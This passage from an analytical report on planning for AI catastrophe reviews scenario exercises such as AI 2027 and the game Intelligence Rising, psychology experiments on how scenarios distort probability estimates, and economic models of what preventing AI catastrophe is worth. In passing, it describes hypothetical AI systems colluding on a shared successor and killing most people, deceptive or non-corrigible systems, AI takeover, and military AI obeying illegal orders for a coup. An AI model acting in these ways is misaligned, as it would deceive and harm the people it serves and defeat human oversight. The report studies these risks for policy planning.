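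The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee continues, and the American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other and later kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down and the company builds safer systems, which leaves a handful of people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world.

The second ending is more hopeful, yet it comes closer to an AI-enabled coup than anything in the British or CFG scenarios, probably because of the level of detail. A writer can say that "the United States controls access" without deciding who gives the orders, but describing a meeting requires deciding who is in the room and whom the AI will obey. The detail also limits the scenario to one path that splits near the end. If research automation turns out to be slower, or a third country matters more than expected, much of that detail is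 of little use for planning.

### Games, in which players choose

In a written scenario, the author decides what everyone does. In a game, players make those decisions, and they may do something the author would not have thought of. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. The sessions took place from September 2020 to July 2024.

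Players form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Each team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out the results. If a team finishes the most advanced kind of AI, a roll of the dice, adjusted for earlier safety work, usually decides whether it is safe.

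In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. No team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many of the players worked in AI governance or were training to.

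The attacks fit the previous section's theory of war, in which a side that expects to fall behind does better to fight now than to trust a promise. Players behaved this way even though they knew the dangers and had nothing at stake but a game.

It is harder to judge how far this applies to real governments. The designers wrote the rules to make companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments react too slowly is partly an assumption. Players also know when the game is about to end, so a team can break a treaty on the last turn without facing the consequences. The evidence is thin because it consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper, and who had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

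Players in the games often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators wondered whether this was good judgement or a failure of imagination, given what the East India Company once achieved. The games also have no teams for the courts, the army or the voters, so they are unlikely to reveal how a leader might get around these groups or how the public might slowly lose its influence.

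A race between the United States and China appears in all four exercises, and both *AI 2027* and CFG describe AI systems agreeing on a common successor. This agreement is much weaker evidence that the dangers are real than it would be from groups that had never spoken, because the exercises draw on the same small circle of people. Kokotajlo and a colleague from the AI Futures Project advised CFG, and two of CFG's other advisers also helped the Government Office for Science.

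### Two sets of plans that missed

Planners have chosen unrepresentative scenarios before. In the years after the September 2001 attacks, US homeland security officials drew up 15 national planning scenarios and used them to decide which emergency capabilities the country needed. Twelve concerned terrorism. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane, the kind of disaster that killed more than a thousand people when Katrina struck in August 2005.

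Recent events surely influenced the choice, but terrorist attacks are also unusually easy to turn into exercises. Writers can specify a date, a place, the number of casualties and the agency in charge, and start the exercise when the attack happens. A gradual loss of human influence has no such starting point, which is probably a large part of why planning libraries favour dangers with a clear trigger.

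As with the British risk register, some preparations work for several causes, so the skew did less harm than one would expect from the numbers. But few preparations for a cyberattack would help against a head of state whose AI systems follow orders exactly.

Britain's influenza plan failed in a different way. Officials had correctly put a pandemic at the top of the national risk register, but their 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. It therefore focused on treating the sick and keeping services running while staff were ill, and the government stockpiled influenza antivirals. Those drugs did not work against COVID-19, and the strategy had made little provision for the mass testing, contact tracing and restrictions on movement that the disease required.

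A planner who sees "loss of control" on a list of AI scenarios could wrongly assume that preparing for one version of it covers the others. Preparations for one deceptive system at a leading company, as in Take-Off, might do little against thousands of modified open models or several misaligned systems that cooperate. Testing two or three different mechanisms for the same outcome would be an easy precaution.

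### Working backwards from a failure

The British office recommends an exercise called backcasting, in which planners describe the future they want and work back through the steps that would lead there. They could also start from a future they want to avoid, ask what must have happened just before it, and repeat the question until they reach a decision that someone will soon have to make.

Suppose a president has cancelled elections in 2034 and the army's AI systems are keeping order in the streets. The systems must have obeyed an illegal order. Either their developers trained them to put the president above the law, or someone altered them later and nobody noticed. If they were trained that way, the army probably bought them under a contract that did not settle whose orders took priority. If they were altered, nobody independent had the right to inspect them. A defence ministry could change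 the contract terms and create a right to inspect long before it bought any such systems.

Starting from an outcome and working backward suits strange and severe scenarios better than using scenario axes, because the outcome cannot drop out along the way. It would also work for slow dangers. For example, planners could begin with a benefits office where nobody can decide a difficult case without AI, and ask when the last employee able to do so retired.

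Working backward from an imagined failure has weaknesses too. Someone has to think of a failure before planners can study it, so the list of failures needs to come from outside the planning team's usual circle, for example from published lists of AI risks. An inventive planner can also find a path from the present to almost any disaster. Tracing that path may reveal a cheap safeguard, but the path's existence is hardly evidence that anyone will take it.

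### What a set of scenarios cannot show

Scenario sets of this kind do not show how likely each scenario is. The Government Office for Science left likelihoods out of its scope. CFG considered assigning them but decided against it so that readers would think about each future and the decisions leading to it. The planners chose the five scenarios for their variety, so being one of five does not give a scenario a 20% chance. The British scenarios can also overlap or turn into one another, so any probabilities assigned to them would not have to add up to 100%.

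Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely. If a scenario depends on 20 developments, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the probability that all 20 happen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Yet readers may find a vivid story more probable than a vague one, an effect psychologists have tested in experiments.

How often something happens in a game is also weak evidence of how likely it is in reality. Even if all 43 sessions had ended with a deployment decision and no team had waited, this would at most suggest that waiting is rare among people who play this game under these rules. A chief executive with shareholders, lawyers and a family might be more or less cautious than the players.

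A policy that works in all five scenarios could still fail in one that the planners left out, so how reassuring a good stress test result is depends on how well the scenarios were chosen. Similarly, if a department set its budget by counting the dangers in a scenario library, its spending would mostly reflect which axes the planners chose to build the scenarios around.

Even the range that experts consider plausible can be too narrow. The designers of the game *Intelligence Rising* made its AI progress faster than they expected in reality, partly to unsettle the players. By 2024, they found that the game's pace had been more accurate than their own estimates.

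## Experiments on what scenarios do to people's judgement

Planners write scenarios to help people make better decisions, but researchers have rarely checked whether the scenarios do this. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 ways to build scenarios and notes that few have been tested for effectiveness. The existing experiments suggest that scenarios can make people worse at estimating probabilities but may help them revise their plans.

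### Why a detailed story seems likelier

The probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. For example, a flood caused by an earthquake can't be more probable than a flood from any cause, because the second category includes the first. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule, an error they called the conjunction fallacy.

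In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students about the following year. Half estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake.

Professional forecasters made a larger error. The 115 participants were attending a forecasting conference in Istanbul, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

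Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. An invasion would make a diplomatic break quite likely, and people don't lower that estimate enough to allow for the chance that no invasion happens. Similarly, someone who accepts that a president with an obedient robot army could seize power may forget to ask how likely the president is to get such an army.

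Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first group had overlooked. In that case, the lower estimate was the mistake. This cannot explain the result of another experiment, in which 147 students answered both questions. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the share of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for the share who had had a heart attack at all.

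When the researchers instead asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% of students made the error. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear when questions are worded as frequencies. In this experiment, that wording removed more than half of the errors, so it would be worth asking experts in how many of 100 possible futures a catastrophe happens, though it may work less well for imaginary futures than for men in a health survey.

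Scenarios also make dangers that follow a single plot seem more likely than equally probable dangers with many possible causes. Suppose an AI takeover requires five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before. Its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Now suppose society could break down in any of ten independent ways, each with a 4% chance. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who estimate by scenario will rate the takeover as more likely, because each of its steps looks likely while each route to breakdown looks unlikely. Anyone who relied on scenarios would therefore tend to underestimate a diffuse failure such as Barak's "hot mess".

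### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem when he asked political experts to imagine different futures for Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158% (Econlib, 2006). Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, because a possibility seems more likely once people divide it into specific versions.

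For example, an official might put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 10% and the chance of none at 90%. The official then reads four stories and estimates how likely each is to be the first catastrophe, giving 7% for an engineered pandemic, 6% for a takeover, 5% for a coup and 4% for a war. These add up to 22%, so the total including "no catastrophe" is now 112%. Dividing every figure by 1.12 brings the total back to 100% but leaves the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, twice the original estimate.

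We can't tell from the arithmetic which estimate was wrong. Perhaps the official had never thought about coups, and 10% was too low. Tetlock could compare his experts' estimates with what happened, and found that the exercise had led them to raise the probabilities of events that did not occur. This is fairly weak evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy, because it comes from only two topics and the same estimates would have looked better if Canada had broken up.

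Derbyshire and colleagues describe another possible defence, which is that probabilities make sense only when one can list every possible outcome, and scenario planning is for situations where nobody can. But this does not justify a total of 158%, because the probabilities of an incomplete list of outcomes should add up to less than 100%.

In Tetlock's wider research, "foxes", who consider many points of view, predicted events better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. But foxes who specialised in the topic, the experts one would most want at a scenario workshop, inflated their probabilities the most. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book, the inflation was greater for stories about change than for stories about continuity, and it grew with the amount of detail. Scenarios of AI catastrophe usually involve both great change and a lot of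 detail. Surveys that describe many dangers and ask about them one at a time, as the 2026 Delphi study did, could produce inflated estimates for the same reason.

Some of the inconsistency is easy to correct. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that adjusting each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent, and then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. In the same study, a standard technique for comparing hypotheses neither protected analysts from unpacking effects nor made them more accurate. The official's 20% is an example of why making one person's probabilities consistent may not be enough without the averaging.

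### Effects on confidence and framing

Businesses often use scenarios to reduce overconfidence. A manager who is 90% sure that next year's sales will be between 100 and 110 units is overconfident if sales fall outside such ranges much more than a tenth of the time. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker had MBA students choose issues they knew about, such as a company's profit margin, and found that they gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker thinks scenarios counteract overconfidence with another bias, because people find detailed stories too believable and so take more possibilities seriously.

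That experiment had no control group, and another study found the opposite. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek in which undergraduates forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate up to five decades ahead. Those who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

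Extreme scenarios can also backfire. *Scenario Planning*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports Schoemaker's finding that people who had to think of reasons for an extreme outcome sometimes narrowed their ranges because they did not believe their own reasons. A sceptical official who has to invent a path to human extinction might therefore become more certain that it will not happen. Tetlock's experts had the opposite problem, so the same exercise could push two people in different directions.

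In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students charts of past demand for six products and asked them to forecast demand for the next week. Some students also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. The correct forecast was always 125 units, because the charts showed only random variation around that number. Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units on average, while those with scenarios missed by about 24 and made worse production decisions. Nearly all the students underestimated how much demand could vary, with or without scenarios.

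The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest figure and discounted the other. If demand had just risen, for example, they paid more attention to the optimistic scenario. Giving policymakers one scenario of rapid AI progress and one of slow progress would therefore not guarantee a balanced view. They could make the same mistake if they read both in the week after an impressive new model came out.

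There is better evidence that scenarios help people choose between options. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, people may support a safety test that catches 90% of dangerous models but reject one that misses 10%. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the improvement in quality may only mean that they felt better about them.

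Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a more objective test. Players in a strategy game with many rounds had to abandon a previously successful strategy to keep succeeding, and analysing several scenarios helped them do so. This is closer to what governments need from scenarios, though the players didn't have to admit a mistake to voters or colleagues.

### Investment decisions by working experts

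Most of these participants were students, but Phadnis and colleagues studied company executives, government planners and other experts at three workshops on American transport. The experts' advice would inform real decisions about which roads, ports and railways to build over the next 30 years. Each expert judged a list of investments, spent the morning on one scenario, and then judged the investments again. In the afternoon they heard about the other scenarios and judged the investments a third time.

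At the two workshops that measured confidence, experts changed between 55% and 70% of their judgements from the first round to the last, but their average confidence hardly changed. At one of the workshops, held at a port, it went from 81.1% to 81.4%.

The scenario an expert studied in the morning affected their judgements. Among the port judgements that changed, 63% became more favourable when the investment was useful in that expert's scenario, and 69% became less favourable when it was wasteful there. This result is partly circular, because the groups themselves voted on which investments were useful in their scenario. Still, it suggests a risk for any department that works through only one scenario. Officials who spent a day on a cyberattack scenario would probably become more enthusiastic about cyber defence, whatever its merits compared with preventing a coup.

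Scenarios led experts to change only about 36% of the judgements they had been completely certain of, compared with roughly 70% of those they had held with less confidence. An official who already considers a danger absurd may be equally hard to persuade.

The third workshop asked 27 experts how far to commit to specific projects. The share of their recommendations that favoured the least flexible option, building particular projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. Flexibility is useful if nobody knows which future will arrive, but it is not always an advantage. For example, a rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders protects people only if a leader cannot easily relax it later.

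None of the workshops had a control group, so some of these changes could have come from a day of discussion with other experts rather than from the scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues also did not measure how long the changes lasted or whether the new advice was better.

### Stories about AI and the public

Critics worry that existential-risk scenarios distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed different portrayals of AI's risks to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation. People who saw the existential-risk stories became more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about present harms.

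This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. But budgets and parliamentary timetables are fixed in a way that worry is not. A legislator could become more concerned about AI takeover, remain just as concerned about discrimination, and still move three of a committee's ten hearings from discrimination to takeover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

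Stories can also increase support for a policy, at least for a short time. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reported two experiments in which some participants wrote a story about their own future with help from AI, some read a story by an expert, and others used the system to write about something unrelated. One experiment (1,007 participants) was about cuts to science funding, and people imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other (894 participants) was about a cyberattack on satellites.

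Compared with reading the expert's story, writing a personal one made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. It raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and support for satellite security by 0.54. The average person who wrote about a satellite attack was therefore more supportive than about 70% of those who read the expert's story; the figure for science funding was about 56%. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on support for science funding was too small to distinguish from zero.

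Neither experiment concerned an AI catastrophe, and both measured people's opinions rather than the accuracy of those opinions. A scenario can make a risk feel closer even if the risk is no more likely. If scenarios work for neglected dangers, they will presumably work for exaggerated ones too, so public support could come to depend on whose risks have the best stories.

Estimates of probability shifted more after a talk and discussion about existential risk at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 attendees before and after. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and estimates changed most among people who knew least about the subject. The paper interprets the change as people updating their beliefs, and some may have heard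 good arguments for the first time. But there was no control group, people who attend such an event are unusually interested in the subject, and nobody knows whether 70% is closer to the truth than 50%.

Higher estimates do not necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), whose team includes campaigners and a member of the Centre for Future Generations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure. In their own tests, messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, did better. Campaigners might therefore win more support for checks on powerful AI by talking about layoffs rather than extinction, though the resulting laws might do little to prevent extinction.

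### Separating the stories from the estimates

The experiments give reasonable support to the idea that scenarios can widen the list of dangers people take seriously, and can help people test and revise plans, especially if everyone works through several futures. Scenarios are a poor way to estimate how likely each danger is, because people tend to give more weight to whatever they have just imagined in detail.

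A government could assign these tasks to separate groups. One would write the scenarios and test policies against them. The other, which had not read the scenarios, would receive a plain list of the dangers. It would estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, then divide that estimate among the listed dangers, with a share for any not listed. This would stop the estimates for individual dangers from adding up to more than the overall estimate. It would not remove every bias, since people may divide a total fairly evenly among whatever categories they see. This might partly explain why the five named scenarios in the 2020 survey of AI researchers received such similar estimates.

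## Economic models of what preventing an AI catastrophe is worth

A government that has estimated the probability of a catastrophe must still decide how much to spend on reducing it. For road barriers and toxic chemicals, governments usually make this decision with cost-benefit analysis, and several economists have extended the method to AI. Their estimates of what prevention is worth are often enormous, but depend on a few uncertain assumptions.

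### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year and would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. Researchers estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by measuring how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

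The United States has about 340 million people. Cutting the risk of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 lives on average. At $10 million per life, that is worth $3.4 trillion, or roughly 12% of the country's annual output. This counts only Americans alive now. Future generations would add to the total, but how much they should count is an ethical question for the next section.

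The method works best for small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death cannot pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance, so multiplying up from small risks overstates what people would pay to avoid large ones.

### A package that passes the ordinary test

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using published estimates, it puts the average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

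"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assumes it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even with a low value of $7 million per life and a steep discount for benefits that arrive in ten years, the package is worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that benefit goes to Americans already alive.

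Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should fund every measure against catastrophe that passes this test. They advise people who care about the distant future to ask for no more than this, except for measures that citizens are willing to pay for, because voters would reject the extra sacrifices. They also expect diminishing returns. Suppose safer laboratories would halve the chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and monitoring wastewater would halve the chance that an escape becomes an existential catastrophe. If the risk of such a catastrophe starts at 1%, safer laboratories reduce it by 0.5 percentage points, and monitoring then reduces it by only 0.25.

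The weak point is the 0.1-point reduction, which they defend as easy to achieve but do not measure. If the package achieved half that reduction, it would be worth $323 billion on the cautious assumptions and would fail the test. It would still pass on their less cautious assumptions about the value of life and discounting.

The three dangers also contribute very unequally to the total. Of about $320 billion in itemised costs, roughly $300 billion goes to preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance, although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk. The pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only prevented outbreaks as bad as COVID-19, for which there is a historical record. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, but the AI measures cost far less. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it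 lowered the probability of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points (1 in 65,000).

### Trading growth against extinction

Preventing an AI catastrophe could also mean giving up some of AI's benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In the simplest version, advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

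v(c) = g / δ,

where g is the extra growth, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, v(c) is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000. At first, a 1% risk costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings a 10% gain, so it is worth taking. A 2% risk would cost 12%, so society should stop at once.

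As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to another 10% of consumption, at a rate that depends on their risk aversion. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Society would run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, well-being can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however much people consume. Society would stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

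Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up". A second version of the model avoids them by calculating the highest acceptable one-off risk of immediate extinction, shown in the table.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (nearly log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

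The last column assumes that AI also cures enough disease to double life expectancy to 200 years. Longer lives do not lose their value as people get richer, so even cautious people would accept far larger gambles. The result depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks.

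The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. If a two-year delay would halve the risk, accepting the full risk now could be a mistake even if that risk were below the cutoff.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones takes up safety spending in a later paper. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks what share of income, s, society should spend to make it safer. The answer satisfies

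s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending. With η = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model replaces η with more detailed assumptions. At the baseline values, the recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even with no weight on future generations. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this recommendation.

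| Assumption | Baseline | Alternatives | Recommended share of GDP a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0.5% or 2% | 8.3% or 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% or 80% | 5.9% or 20.8% |
| Share of that removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 20% or 80% | 7.2% or 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million or $15 million | 8.3% or 20.2% |
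| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 or 20 | 16.9% or 10.2% |
| Future people counted | None | As many as are alive today | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high given the paper's own figures. Jones calculates that removing the entire 1% risk would be worth about 1.2 years' income per person. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, and in the model it removes only a third of the risk. The cause appears to be that the model measures spending against a decade's income but the value of life against a single year's.

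Measuring both in years changes the baseline answer to zero, because the first dollar of spending would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety. With the other assumptions unchanged, a risk of about 2.6% would justify spending 1% of GDP a year, a 5% risk about 8%, and a 10% risk about 16%. The simple equation has the same problem, so if the spending lasts ten years, its 1.8% should be about 0.18% a year. The simulated averages are probably too high as well.

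Heavy spending is therefore justified only if the risk is higher than Jones assumes or the measures are more effective. Many AI researchers put the risk above 2.6%, though usually over a longer period. The calculation also concerns spending on the scale of whole percentages of GDP. A small programme could still be an excellent investment if its first few billion dollars went to unusually effective work, as Shulman and Thornley expect.

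### A tree of scenarios

Jones treats extinction as a single event. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, separate the steps that could lead to it. ("P(doom)" is the usual slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their tree has four branching points:

1. Transformative AI arrives, with probability p₁.
2. AI takes over the most important decisions, with probability p₂.
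3. Its goals are misaligned from the start, with probability p₃.
4. If its goals are good at first, it is "non-corrigible", meaning that it will not correct them when circumstances change or someone discovers a mistake. This has probability p₄.

Doom can follow from the third step or the fourth, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every step has a 50% chance, this gives 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Other combinations give nearly the same total, such as 19.5% if transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of being misaligned and a 50% chance of being non-corrigible. A single p(doom) doesn't show where the chance of avoiding doom comes from. In the first case, about 60% of that chance comes from AI never arriving, while in the second, keeping people in charge matters most.

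The delayed route to doom lets the model include side effects that build up over time, such as pollution or a loss of human purpose. But Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates for the four steps and chose illustrative numbers themselves.

They then compare a future without transformative AI, in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one in which AI takes over and growth might reach 30%. The next table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction that a planner acting for humanity would accept for that growth, assuming a discount rate of 3%.

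| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 (log utility) | 45% |
| 1.5 (their preferred value) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

At their preferred value, almost any expert estimate of p(doom) would be too high to justify building transformative AI, and they conclude that nobody should build it unless it is almost completely safe. If the danger rises steadily as people consume more, their planner would essentially never build it. With a risk aversion of 2, even a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction is too high, whatever the later risks.

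Very patient planners can reach the same conclusion for a different reason. If well-being can rise without limit and the discount rate is low enough, the slow, safe future has infinite total value, while a faster future that is certain to end has finite value, however rich people become before then.

Growiec and Prettner accept a risk of only 0.001%, whereas Jones, with the same risk aversion and infinite consumption, accepts 7%. Most of the difference comes from how much they assume life is worth. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum at which life has any value. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, that minimum would be little more than a dollar a year. At their preferred risk aversion, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas people's choices about dangerous jobs suggest about 6.

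Using 6 instead, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%, which seriously weakens the argument for near-perfect safety. It does not make a 16% gamble wise, because the model also assumes that success brings 30% growth forever and that there is no safer way to get some of that growth.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to remove the danger if nobody could stop AI. With log utility, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Most of that payment would come from future wealth. At 30% growth, people who gave up that much would return to today's standard of living in about seven years and then keep getting richer. The figure is the most that complete safety is worth, so spending that much would make sense only if it removed the danger completely.

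### Whether spending would work

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on this number. It models a leading AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and building stronger models. In the model, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe at close to 1% without delaying development by more than a year, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

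In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further protection, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This would take at least 17.2 months even if the company used all its computing power, and the deadline is 30 months. If research were half as productive as assumed, it would take more than 34 months, and no plan could meet both the safety limit and the deadline. At fairly low productivity, one plan that starts with safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

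These numbers rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than on measurements. But Gan's approach has an advantage over recommending a share of GDP to spend, because time and computing power may limit safety research more than money does. It also suggests that it could be worth paying just to learn how productive the research is.

Another problem is that the models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner assume one planner decides for everyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing companies instead. In this model, once the market passes a critical size, companies race to build AGI even though they expect to lose from achieving it. Giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI's arrival, but can raise or lower the danger, depending on the size of the market. A subsidy that looks worthwhile to a single planner could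 therefore do harm in a race. Rules that change what companies gain from speed might achieve more and cost the government very little.

### Discounting and slow dangers

Economists usually give future benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 3%, a dollar's worth of harm a century from now counts as 5 cents today. At 7%, the rate in Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, it counts as about a tenth of a cent.

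A small change in the discount rate can therefore matter more than everything else about a slow danger. One of Growiec and Prettner's examples assumes log utility, 30% growth, and an AI that is certain to cause extinction a century after taking over. People would give up 92% of their consumption each year to prevent this at a discount rate of 3%, but only 27% at 5%.

However, caring more about the future can also justify taking more risk. In Jones's model of growth and extinction, with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would benefit from longer lives. A government that wanted to protect the future could therefore use the model to justify either caution or a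 very high risk, depending on how much it expected AI to reduce the death rate.

### Catastrophes that people survive

The value of a statistical life puts a price only on deaths. At $10 million per death, preventing a coup that would kill 100,000 people is worth $1 trillion, but preventing a bloodless coup that would produce a permanent dictatorship is worth nothing by this method.

Growiec and Prettner measure well-being by humanity's total consumption, however it is distributed, so a world in which one ruling family consumed nearly everything would score as well as one in which everybody was rich, if total consumption were the same. They acknowledge that a planner who cared about inequality would see greater dangers in AI than their results show.

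Their model fits gradual disempowerment poorly too. They include permanent disempowerment in "doom", but assign it the same value as extinction in their calculations. Their best outcome also requires AI to take over, because they expect human decisions to slow the economy down. A future in which people lived comfortably under benevolent AI would count as a complete success, even if they could never take back control. Kulveit and colleagues would consider this close to the catastrophe they warn about.

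*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) more generally criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. The value of prevention also depends on the amount of harm. If a disempowered population kept half of its well-being, preventing that outcome would be worth about half as much as preventing equally likely extinction. None of these models estimates what fraction of its well-being such a population would keep.

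Extreme suffering is missing from these models because their mathematical assumptions rule out any outcome worse than death. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero, and Growiec and Prettner also assume that well-being never falls below zero while people live. The equations would be easy to change, but somebody would have to decide how far below zero to place extreme suffering and whether to count digital minds at all.

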